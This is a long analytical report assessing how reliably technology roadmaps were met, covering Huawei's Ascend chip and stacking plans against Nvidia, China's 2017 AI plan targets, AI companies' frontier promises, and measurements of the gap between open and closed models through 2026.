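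Close to half of Huawei's computing power in 2026 depends on foreign memory, most of which it can't replace. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in late 2024, just before American controls on it took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Huawei's 910C chip also contained processor dies from TSMC. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company.

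These estimates are rough. The smuggling figure comes from unusual jumps in revenue at two distributors of Samsung parts, and Epoch AI calls it highly speculative. The total agrees with a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. That is limited confirmation, because the 950PR row also comes from a press report of Huawei's shipping plans, and both figures would be too high if Huawei fell short of them. The comparison with Nvidia is more reliable, because Huawei reaches only 6 percent even at the top of Epoch AI's range.

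Huawei's count of supernodes gives a partial check. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) and 杨's account of the speech make clear that the thousand or more deployed systems use the 910C. 董 attributed them to the 950, which would have been a much bigger achievement because that chip was only months old. Each 910C supernode holds up to 384 chips. Xu had counted more than 300 systems a year earlier, so Huawei added roughly 700, or at most about 270,000 chips. That is a minority of its output on any estimate, so most Ascend chips must go into ordinary servers.

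### Three to four years behind, on schedule

Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will stay three to four years behind even if it delivers its full roadmap. This is partly because the 970, due in late 2028, is the first Ascend chip that comes close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. The forecast predates Huawei's September changes, which narrow the gap slightly. Under the old plan, Huawei would have matched Nvidia's 2022 H100 about five years after its release, and a 960DT in early 2027 would cut that to somewhat over four.

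The performance gap is also growing. Nvidia's current B300 does 13.5 petaflops with four-bit numbers, nearly 7 times as much as a 950. Its successor, Rubin, will be about 17.5 times as fast as the 950, the gap Epoch AI projected for 2027. If the 960DT arrives on its new date with 4 petaflops, the gap will be closer to 9 times for most of that year, still wider than the 950's gap with the B300.

Xu promised four times the computing power between the 950 and the 970, but better transistors can provide only a small part of that. SMIC has no EUV machines, and the 970 will probably use a process only about 20 percent denser than the 950's. That leaves a factor of about 3.3, which has to come mostly from using more silicon, though higher clock speeds or a better layout could contribute. A 950 contains two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, so a 970 of similar design would need around 2,700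 square millimetres, or nearly seven such dies in one package. Epoch AI is right to call this a packaging roadmap, and each extra die adds another chance of a fault when Huawei's suppliers assemble the package.

Nvidia is also enlarging its packages, and its transistors are denser. In 2028 its Feynman generation will reportedly stack two layers of logic made on TSMC's 1.6-nanometre process, giving it nearly four times as many transistors per square millimetre as an Ascend chip of the same year.

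Memory limits how many chips Huawei can make. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power out of each gigabyte. Together, these advantages make Nvidia's output about 200 times what Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM alone. By 2028 the Chinese memory maker CXMT should be producing far more, reducing Nvidia's memory advantage to 11 times. But Nvidia's better chips will by then get 9 times as much computing power out of each gigabyte, so its total advantage will still be about 100 times. Even if smuggling brought in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supply in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, Huawei would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

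The 1 percent estimate is probably too low as a forecast of everything Huawei will ship, because it leaves out chips without HBM. One of these, the 950PR, provides over two-fifths of Huawei's computing power in 2026. Epoch AI saw no sign in the published specifications that Huawei would release another chip with cheaper memory, but in September Huawei split the 960 into DT and PR versions, as it had the 950. If the 960PR also uses cheaper memory, Huawei's share could stay closer to its present 4 percent.

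Huawei compares better on some measures. Decode depends on memory bandwidth, and the 950DT has half the bandwidth of Nvidia's B300 for about half the assumed price, so the two may offer similar decode performance for the money. TrendForce reported in June that DeepSeek's newer V4 model already runs on the Ascend 950, and Wang said that developers had trained more than 40 models on Ascend from the start. If Chinese companies keep optimising for Ascend because they can't get enough other chips, the software gap will shrink faster than the hardware gap. Huawei's chips could then be good enough for most Chinese customers by 2030 while still trailing Nvidia's.

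### Stacked logic and the 1.4-nanometre claim

At an international circuits conference in May 2026, Huawei promised that by 2031 it would make chips with the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process without using EUV machines. It called the plan Tau Scaling, after the Greek letter engineers use for a delay. Huawei aims to stop judging progress by transistor size and to reduce the time a system spends computing and moving data by any available means, including faster links between chips, better software and a technique called LogicFolding.

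LogicFolding means cutting a block of logic in two and putting one half on top of the other. Chipmakers already stack memory, joining the layers with tiny beads of solder. Logic needs far more connections than solder allows, so Huawei bonds copper pads on the two dies directly to each other. Signals that used to cross the chip sideways can then take a short vertical path. Since the slowest path on a chip limits its clock speed, shorter paths can make the chip faster, and they also save power.

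Huawei's first product with LogicFolding is a processor for its Mate 90 phone. Huawei reports a density of 238 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 155 million for its 2025 phone chip, along with 41 percent lower power and a 13 percent higher peak clock speed. It calculates the 238 million figure by counting the transistors on both layers and dividing by the area of one.

The dispute is mainly about this way of counting. Density on a manufacturing process normally refers to a single layer, and stacking chips means printing and paying for extra silicon. Defenders of Huawei's method can answer that space inside a phone or a chip package is limited, so designers care about transistors per square millimetre of footprint. That is a fair point about the product, but it isn't evidence that SMIC can print smaller features.

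Huawei's density figures aren't on the same scale as TSMC's either. Epoch AI's figure for SMIC's best process is 113 million transistors per square millimetre, so Huawei's starting figure of 155 million must use a more generous measure. If both describe the same process, the phone chip's 238 million is equivalent to about 174 million on Epoch AI's scale. TSMC reaches 224 million on that scale with one layer.

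The second layer also adds less than it could. Two full layers of the 2025 design would give 310 million, but Huawei got 238 million, so stacking added only a little more than half a layer's worth. A teardown of the chip is consistent with this, as it found that the lower layer holds mostly cache (small, fast memory for data the processor is about to use) and input/output circuits. Memory is easier to stack than logic because it runs cooler and tolerates defects better. But the main promise of LogicFolding was to shorten the paths inside the logic, and putting cache underneath tests only a small part of that. So far Huawei has proved that it can bond two working layers in a phone chip.

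Huawei's schedule leaves the hardest step until last. Density would rise by about 5 percent a year to 292 million in 2030, close to the limit for two layers, and then jump by 37 percent to 400 million in 2031. Huawei hasn't explained the jump, which would take a third layer or a much denser design. It could therefore meet every annual target through 2030 without showing that the 2031 target is possible.

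Huawei will not use stacking in its AI chips until the Ascend 990 in 2030. One reason is that AI chips use larger dies, which are more likely to have defects. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work. At the same defect rate, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. Stacking two untested phone dies would produce a working pair about half the time, compared with less than 2 percent of the time for two untested large dies. Manufacturers can avoid much of that loss by testing dies before bonding them, but they still lose the defective ones. Stacked AI chips are also harder to cool, because an AI chip gives off hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip, and the heat from one layer has to escape through the other.

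Huawei has some advantages. Chinese companies have decades of experience in packaging chips, and the memory maker YMTC already uses the same bonding method. American export controls don't cover most of the bonding machines, though they do cover some of the tools needed for three or more layers. Besi, the Dutch company that leads the market for bonding machines, made 27 percent of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent in the last quarter, which suggests that Chinese factories are preparing to do more bonding.

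Huawei could make a 400-million-transistor chip by 2031, but it is unlikely to. Calling the chip equivalent to 1.4 nanometres would still be misleading, because it would use more power and cost more than a true 1.4-nanometre chip, and TSMC plans to have that process in production two or three years earlier.

### Modest about chips, bold about systems

Three months before Xu's speech, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the *People's Daily* that the company's chips were still a generation behind American ones and that the United States had exaggerated Huawei's achievements. Xu said in 2025, repeating a point from the year before, that mainland China would lag in manufacturing processes "for a relatively long time". In the same speech he claimed that Huawei's SuperPoD would "far exceed its counterparts across all major metrics".

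Xu said that the Atlas 950 SuperPoD would have 6.7 times the computing power of an Nvidia system planned for 2026. The SuperPoD has 8,192 chips, 114 times as many as the Nvidia system's 72 (Nvidia's original name for the system counted its 144 dies instead). By Xu's own numbers, therefore, each Nvidia chip has as much computing power as about 17 of Huawei's. This is the same gap that Epoch AI calculated, though few headlines about Xu's claim compared the individual chips.

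Ren's modesty is little evidence that Huawei plays down its chips to avoid sanctions, a possible motive Cooter mentioned. If it did, its chips should be better than Ren implied. But when he spoke, Huawei's best chip was worth about four-fifths of an H100, and Nvidia had been selling the next generation for months. Huawei was more than one generation behind, and its best chip relied on dies and memory from abroad, so Ren had slightly overstated its position.

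Huawei has reasons to sound weak. Washington could tighten export controls if the company looks dangerous, and the Chinese government will keep paying to close the gap if it believes the gap is large. The reasons to sound strong are more immediate. Chinese customers choosing between Ascend and Nvidia want a supplier that will stay competitive, and Huawei is now looking for buyers in Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Claims that Huawei is catching up also help people who argue that export controls have failed.

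The chip dates are the best place to look for deliberate caution. A missed date would have looked like proof that the sanctions were working, so in September 2025 Huawei had a strong incentive to promise only what it was sure of. It met the date for the 950PR and was a little early with the 950DT. Within a year it moved the 960DT forward by nine months, which suggests that the original date had some slack in it, especially as the chip needs no new process. Huawei may also have relaxed the milestone from "available" to "ready". With supply still short of demand, a chip that arrives nine months early in small numbers would change the date score much more than the amount of computing power in China.

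## Plans and promises to reach the AI frontier

Huawei's chips go mostly to Chinese companies, many of which are trying to build AI models as good as the American ones. The Chinese government set dates for that goal five years before ChatGPT, when the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) lists the plan's three steps, each with two monetary targets and a less precise goal for technology.

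| By | Core AI industry | Related industries | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | "In step with globally advanced levels" |
| 2025 | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | Some technologies and applications world-leading |
| 2030 | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | Theories, technologies and applications world-leading, and China the main centre of AI innovation |

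The title of Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) overstated the plan by setting the date five years too early. The plan's 2025 goal was for only "some technologies and applications" to be world-leading.

### The money targets

By the government's own figures, China hit the later money targets years early. In June 2022 the industry minister, Xiao Yaqing, valued the core AI industry at more than 400 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *Value of China's core AI industry surpasses 400 bln yuan* (2022). That was the target for the end of 2025, so the slip ratio is 0.58. Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026) reports that a later minister, Li Lecheng, put the 2025 figure at more than 1.2 trillion yuan. This exceeds the 2030 target, so the ratio is at most 0.63.

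Conflicting figures for the industry's size around 2020 make these scores hard to trust. When the plan came out, its 2020 target of 150 billion yuan looked ambitious, at about ten times iiMedia Research's estimate for 2017. In September 2020 a vice minister put the core industry at 51 billion yuan at the end of 2019, according to Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020). Four months later Xinhua reported a figure of 303.1 billion yuan for 2020, up 15.1 percent on the year before, from a research institute under the same ministry. That growth rate implies about 263 billion yuan for 2019, five times the vice minister's figure. The industry therefore had to triple in a year to reach the 2020 target by the vice minister's count, but had already passed it in 2019 by the institute's.

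The low figure doesn't fit the later ones either. To go from 51 billion yuan at the end of 2019 to 400 billion in June 2022, the industry would have had to grow by about 130 percent a year, while the institute was measuring 15 percent. The ministry probably changed what it counted. The State Council hadn't defined the industry when it set its targets, so the ministry could widen the category without breaking a rule. The boom in language models can't explain why the figure reached 400 billion early, because Xiao announced it five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

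"Related industries" can't be scored at all. Almost any factory with a camera that spots defects could count as one.

### "In step" and "some"

In September 2020 the vice minister named image and voice recognition as China's world-class technologies. But the State Council had already claimed in 2017 that China led the world in both, so neither technology is good evidence of progress under the plan.

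The industry ministry's own action plan for 2018 to 2020 included some metrics that DigiChina's *Translation* describes as concrete enough to measure progress. They covered products that already existed, such as speech recognition. Officials could have met them all without noticing the most important development of those years, large language models. OpenAI published GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in May 2020. Huawei's PanGu-α, one of the first Chinese language models of similar size, followed eleven months later. China was therefore behind in language models at the end of 2020.

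The word "some" made the 2025 goal easier to meet. By the end of that year, the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, were Chinese. Li told reporters that China ranked first in the world in downloads of open-source models, which is enough to meet the goal as written. The United States still led in overall capability. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four.

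The State Council's 2017 AI plan aimed for China to reach a world-leading level in some AI technologies and applications by 2025, and in AI overall by 2030. A lasting American lead in general-purpose models would be enough for China to miss the 2030 goal, whether or not it met the plan's targets for the size of its AI industry.

### Promises to match and promises to lead

The best-known promise by a company is the prediction that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made for its Llama models. In a letter published with the open-weight model Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, he wrote that he expected "future Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry" starting the next year. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, still recommends the letter in his *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (2026) as one of the clearest accounts of why Meta gives its models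 away. Zuckerberg worded the prediction as a forecast, but it also worked as a signal to developers, who want to build on the model that will be best next year. In January 2025, four days after DeepSeek released its R1 model, he made a more specific prediction, that he expected "Llama 4 to become the leading state of the art model" that year.

When Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, it advertised that its Maverick model ranked second on LMArena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version that people could download ranked around thirtieth when the site tested it. Meta also announced Behemoth, a far larger model that it claimed already beat the leading models on several science and maths tests while still in training, but never released it. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, said after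 leaving that the team had "fudged" the Llama 4 results a little by using different versions for different tests. On the timeline of key open-weight models in Lambert (2026), *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture from October, Meta's last entry is Llama 3.1.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a shorter promise in the same week as Zuckerberg's letter. Musk wrote that xAI's new computing cluster in Memphis would help it train the "world's most powerful AI by every metric by December this year". Grok 3 arrived on 17 February 2025. It briefly topped LMArena, but it didn't lead on every metric, which almost no model ever does. In August 2025 Musk promised Grok 5 by the end of the year, then moved it to the first quarter of 2026, and missed that date too.

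xAI was much better at building computing clusters than at finishing models. In May 2024 *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that Musk had told investors he wanted a 100,000-chip supercomputer running by the autumn of 2025. Musk announced that the Memphis cluster was online in September 2024. It may not have had enough electricity for all the chips at first, but even counting to the end of that year the slip ratio is about 0.4. The next cluster raised a question of definition. Musk declared it operational in January 2026 as the world's first gigawatt training cluster, and Epoch AI concluded from satellite images that it had cooling for well under half of that.

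Mistral, a French company and Europe's best-known contender, promised less. In a 2023 memo to its first investors, the founders said they planned to beat GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, by the end of that year. Their Mixtral model, released in December, matched or beat GPT-3.5 on most of the tests Mistral published. That month the chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said on French radio that Mistral would release an open model at the level of GPT-4 in 2024. Mistral released Mistral Large 2 that July, and it scored in that range, but companies needed a paid licence to use it commercially.

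The Chinese speech-technology company iFlytek set the most exact deadline. In October 2023 its chairman, Liu Qingfeng, said that its Spark model would match GPT-4 in the first half of 2024. On 27 June 2024, three days before the deadline, the company announced that Spark had matched GPT-4 Turbo on tests the company had chosen itself.

| Company | Promise published | Promise | Outcome | Slip ratio |
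|---|---|---|---|---|
| iFlytek | October 2023 | Match GPT-4 by mid-2024 | Declared in June 2024 | 1.0 |
| Mistral | December 2023 | Open GPT-4-level model in 2024 | July 2024 | 0.6 |
| xAI | May 2024 | 100,000-chip cluster by autumn 2025 | Running by the end of 2024 | At most 0.4 |
| xAI | July 2024 | Most powerful AI by December 2024 | Grok 3 in February 2025, leading on some tests | 1.3 |
| Meta | July 2024 | Llama the most advanced from 2025 | Not by December 2026 | At least 1.6 |
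| xAI | August 2025 | Grok 5 by the end of 2025 | Not by the end of March 2026 | At least 1.6 |

Meta's ratio gives it until the last day of 2025, which is generous for a promise that began "next year".

Mistral and iFlytek kept promises to match a particular older model. GPT-4 had been on sale since March 2023 and was not going to improve, so each company only had to predict its own progress. Meta and xAI promised to lead, so they also had to predict what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would release. A promise to match an older model is safer, but it is less useful for predicting when the leader will be overtaken. By the time Mistral Large 2 reached GPT-4's level, GPT-4 was 16 months old and OpenAI had already replaced it with a better model.

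### Chinese researchers who expected to stay behind

Several people running China's leading models were much less confident than Zuckerberg or Musk. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a July 2024 interview that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Six months later DeepSeek released R1, which alarmed American investors. But in a December 2025 paper, the company's researchers still wrote that their V3.2 model was trained with less computing power than the leading closed models and knew less about the world as a result.

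On 10 January 2026 several of these researchers spoke at a conference in Beijing. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said there was a less than 20 percent chance that any Chinese company would overtake OpenAI or Anthropic through a fundamental breakthrough within three to five years. He said that the Americans could devote huge amounts of computing power to next-generation research, while his own team was "stretched thin" just meeting demand. Tang Jie, founder of the AI company Zhipu, which had listed its shares in Hong Kong two days earlier, warned people excited by China's open-weight models that "the gap may actually be widening".

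In April 2026 DeepSeek's researchers judged that their V4 model trailed the best American ones by about three to six months. DeepSeek also warned customers that it had too little high-end computing power to serve the larger version widely, and expected to cut the price once Huawei's new supernodes arrived in large numbers.

All these people had reasons to sound cautious, such as wanting more chips or state support. Their remarks can still be tested against measurements, and DeepSeek's is the easiest.

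### The gap in December 2026

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), AI researcher and author Sebastian Raschka compared open-weight models with the best closed models available to the public. He used the Progress Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on one scale. He measured the lag behind the leader in days, counted from the day an open-weight model's weights became public.

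| Model | Company | Weights public | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon (US) | December 2026 | 175 |

Release-day figures flatter the followers, because the lag is shortest then and grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Averages over time are therefore longer. In Epoch AI's index of model capability, the best open-weight models have trailed by four months on average since January 2026.

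The lag also measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, not how long the follower will need to reach the leader's. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading model, scored 368. Only 14 points separated Kimi from Amazon's Ergo, but by Raschka's dates that gap corresponded to 84 days. If the closed models are improving at an increasing rate, Moonshot, Kimi's developer, will need more than 93 days to reach 368 unless its own progress speeds up too.

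DeepSeek's estimate of three to six months was good, since both Raschka's 93 days and Epoch AI's four months fall inside it. Tang's remark is harder to judge. Epoch AI's gap grew from three months, or 7 points on its index, in an earlier estimate to four months and 8 points in 2026, but that change is too small to carry much weight. Raschka's figures for Chinese models instead show the gap narrowing, from 130 days for R1 to 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But according to *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the release of R1, which has the longest lag of any Chinese model in Raschka's list.

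Lin's forecast runs until at least January 2029, so it can't be scored yet. Nothing in the first eleven months counts against it, since no Chinese model led the frontier on 3 December 2026. A company can stay a few months behind for years without overtaking, which is a much better position than "under 20 percent" suggests to a casual reader.

Followers may depend on the leaders even to stay close behind them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company of using thousands of fake accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. This method, called distillation, shortens the lag but can't put the follower in front. The Chinese companies also have far less hardware, since Huawei makes only a few percent of the computing power that Nvidia does.

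Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, describes open models as "in a state of perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new tasks possible. In its *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert was wary of the simple story that China is bound to catch up. Closed laboratories may be able to train directly on user feedback, and he thinks the long-run gap depends more on who earns the revenue to keep investing than on ability.

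Open AI models have been gaining on closed ones, which is a more hopeful trend for the followers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, a group that measures how long a task AI models can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. Closed models doubled the length of task they could handle every 5.5 months, and open models reached the same length about 4.4 months later. That lag means closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long ($2^{4.4/5.5}$). Open models were doubling faster, every 3.9 months, and would catch up after about 11 months if both rates held.

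An extrapolation like that one has already failed. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, published by the AI company Doubleword, based its forecast on a chart of the same kind of lag. On the forecast date, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind.

Raschka's measure compares open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about three months behind the best Chinese one. Chinese companies also keep some of their models closed, so the gap between the countries may be a little smaller than the gap between open and closed models. But as Raschka notes, the leading laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the gap larger.

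### How the leaders did on their own dates

The leaders' target dates serve as a control, as TSMC's did for Intel. In October 2025, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), a repost of an Engadget report, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman thought it "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first goal, which gives a slip ratio of 0.93.

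OpenAI defined the intern itself and also judged whether it had one. *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement included more evidence than most. By mid-August, coding agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day worked by people in the research organisation, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at list prices. But agents did very little high-level planning. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded.

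OpenAI's claim to have an AI research intern is reasonable, since interns can need help, but it is weaker for tasks lasting several days, the hardest part of the definition. Three weeks later, Altman announced without qualification that OpenAI now had its intern, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We now have an AI research intern’*. Anyone who saw only that speech would miss how much the claim depended on OpenAI's own measurements.

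In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about the future of AI, scored 18 months of forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, did worst. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress. Company leaders were the main group who expected too much, and by Todd's reckoning only slightly.

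| Forecast | Made by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Tasks of 3 hours done with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
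| A famous unsolved maths problem solved by about 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers | September 2026 |

The researchers answered the maths question in December 2024. This took less than two years instead of the roughly 29 years forecast, a slip ratio of about 0.06. The forecast was the most pessimistic in any of the cases so far.

Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18. That is a slip ratio of 1 to 3, which looks worse than Intel's median of 1.2 for the processes in its 2021 plan. But these horizons are short, and a one-year error matters far less to someone planning for the next decade than the researchers' 27-year error.

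Todd argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility, so the result favors his view. But he also listed his own misses, including two forecasts that were much too slow and one on revenue that may turn out too high, and anyone can check the numbers.

Like the company leaders, the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, graded it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and their preliminary figure from July 2026 was about 75 percent. At those speeds, a step predicted to take one year would take roughly 1.5 or 1.3 years. But the scenario underestimated the largest AI company's earnings. It predicted $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65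 billion.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that doesn't make clear who runs it, judges the leaders more harshly. By August 2026 it had settled five forecasts and marked four as missed, including Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90 percent of code. The site picks the most prominent predictions and counts any that come true late as misses. Todd would call a forecast that came true a year late mildly optimistic, so both assessments can fit the same record.

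By this standard, xAI's delay with Grok 3 was ordinary for the industry. Meta's record is worse, because it never released its leading Llama model, at a time when AI was advancing faster than almost every outsider had predicted.

### Why model milestones are harder to score than chip dates

Anyone can cut open a processor and measure its transistors, and the answer will be the same in ten years, but a language model's lead depends on the test. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 40 percent at the end of 2025 to 94 percent nine months later. When the leader is that close to the maximum score, a follower can look nearly equal because the test has no harder questions to separate them. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, therefore assigns each benchmark to an era and sets the best result of that era to 100. By that method, Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, scored 39.9 and GPT-3.5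 Turbo scored 75.7.

Two careful methods can also disagree about the same event. Raschka's figure of 71 days for Llama 3.1 counts from 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis found that no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, more than seven months after GPT-4o's release. It credited Llama 3.1 only with closing the gap to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model. Mistral's first promise has the same problem. Mistral's own tests showed its model beating GPT-3.5 in December 2023, but on the SemiAnalysis composite no open model did so until July 2024. The 71 days may also be an underestimate, because Raschka's chart starts in May 2024 and an earlier closed model could have reached Llama's score first.

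Developers can train on public benchmarks, on purpose or by accident, because the questions and answers are online. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The private figure is probably the better guide to how models perform on work with no published answers, and it would make DeepSeek's estimate of 3 to 6 months optimistic.

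The system tested can also differ from the model named in a ranking. Mozilla notes that Artificial Analysis scores Fable 5 as a deployed system with fallbacks, so a weaker model provides some of the answers when safeguards block a request. This lowers the leader's score and makes the gap look smaller than it is. The version of Llama 4 in the ranking was also different from the one available to users.

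Companies can also meet the goal of being "best" in many ways. Mozilla's headline was that open models have "caught up on capability and price", but in its own ranking from 1 September 2026, the four highest-scoring models were all closed and the next four were open. A model three points behind at 60 percent of the price is a good offer for many customers, but it still ranks behind the leader.

A gap in test points doesn't convert neatly into time, either, which Todd admits he had misread. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20, so a follower with a very low score on a hard new test may be fewer months behind than it looks.

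Release dates are as ambiguous for models as they are for chips. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 12 days before releasing its weights. Counting from the announcement puts the model 52 days behind instead of 64.

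## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The errors in the seven cases do not all run in the same direction. Planners were often early on some milestones and late on others in the same document. Numbers in the table's date column are slip ratios.

| Case | Author and audience | Horizon | Type of milestone | Date | Specification | Volume | Gap to the leader | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
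| Fifth Generation, 1981 | MITI committee, for the finance ministry and computer makers | 10 years | Prototype at a set speed | 1.02 | Low end of speed range, half the processors | None promised | Grew | Date right, usefulness overestimated |
| Chip industry roadmaps, 1992–2009 | Chipmakers and suppliers, for one another | Up to 15 years | Next feature size, new equipment | 0.75–1.0 for sizes, 2.0 or more for EUV and larger wafers | Clock speed a seventh of forecast | Part of the definition of production | Authors were the leaders | Pessimistic on size, optimistic on the rest |
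| Exascale, 2010–2018 | Governments, for legislatures and suppliers | 5–9 years | Score on a public benchmark | US 1.39 from the first date, Europe 1.32, China 1.09 or 2.1 | Power nearly met, memory under a third | One machine was enough | Unclear, because China kept machines off the list | Optimistic |
| National chip targets, 2013–2021 | Ministries and committees, for officials, funds and companies | 5–15 years | Share of a market | Shares at least 1.4–1.9, 14 nm 0.85 | 14 nm reached | China 16.6% against 49%, Europe 10% against 20% | SMIC three generations behind in 2020 | Very optimistic |
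| Intel, 2012–2022 | Company, for Congress, shareholders and customers | Up to 4 years | Process ready or in production | 1.3–2.0 before 2021, then a median of 1.2 for volume | Performance per watt met | None promised | Smaller on speed, similar on density | Optimistic |
| Huawei, 2025 | Company, for Chinese customers | Up to 3 years | Chip available | At most 1.0, then 0.90 | Chips mostly as announced, later system cut by nearly three-quarters | No chip numbers promised | Three to four years | Cautious on chip dates, optimistic on systems |
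| AI frontier, 2017–2025 | Chinese government and company leaders, for officials, investors and developers | 5 months to 13 years | Matching or leading other models, size of industry | 0.4 to at least 1.6 | Depends on the test | Computing cluster early | Three to four months for open models | Both |

Seven cases are few enough for chance to produce a pattern. If a tendency held in only half of all roadmaps, five or more out of seven picked at random would still show it 23 percent of the time. These seven were also not picked at random, as they are all famous, all concern computing, and four involve China. They aren't fully independent, since Chinese planners scheduled equipment for the same 450-millimetre wafers that the international chip roadmap had wrongly forecast.

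Recent roadmaps also look more punctual than they will in the end, because early deliveries show up before late ones. Only one of Huawei's original chip dates had passed by early December 2026, and no chip due at the end of that month could yet be late.

### Known next steps and other people's markets

Planners did well when engineers already knew the next step. Chipmakers reached the feature sizes in the 1992 roadmap on time or early, SMIC reached 14 nanometres early, and TSMC met its announced dates. Officials who promised a particular market share did much worse, in China and twice in Europe.

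A market share is hard to promise because planners control at most their country's output, not the size of its market. If a country doubles its chip output in five years while its market grows by 60 percent, its share rises by only a quarter, for example from 16 to 20 percent. Its chipmakers would have grown strongly but still missed most targets.

Intel is an exception, because it knew that 10 and then 7 nanometres came next and was late with both. Chinese carmakers are an exception in the other direction, because they beat a sales target four years early. The state had created much of the demand for their electric cars, so its planners controlled more of the outcome than the chip planners did. The 450-millimetre wafer was also a known next step, but it failed because equipment makers had little to gain from it. In these cases, the number of outsiders who had to cooperate explains a roadmap's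 reliability better than whether the next step was known.

Audits of older forecasts support the technical part of this. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. A panel convened for Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely, but about 80 percent of those on computers and communications. Albright attributed the higher rate to steady trends in cost and capability that were already visible in 1967.

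Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a similar split. They studied 81 forecasts about warfare in 2020 that five writers, one of them a novelist, made in the 1990s. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each forecast's accuracy from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65.

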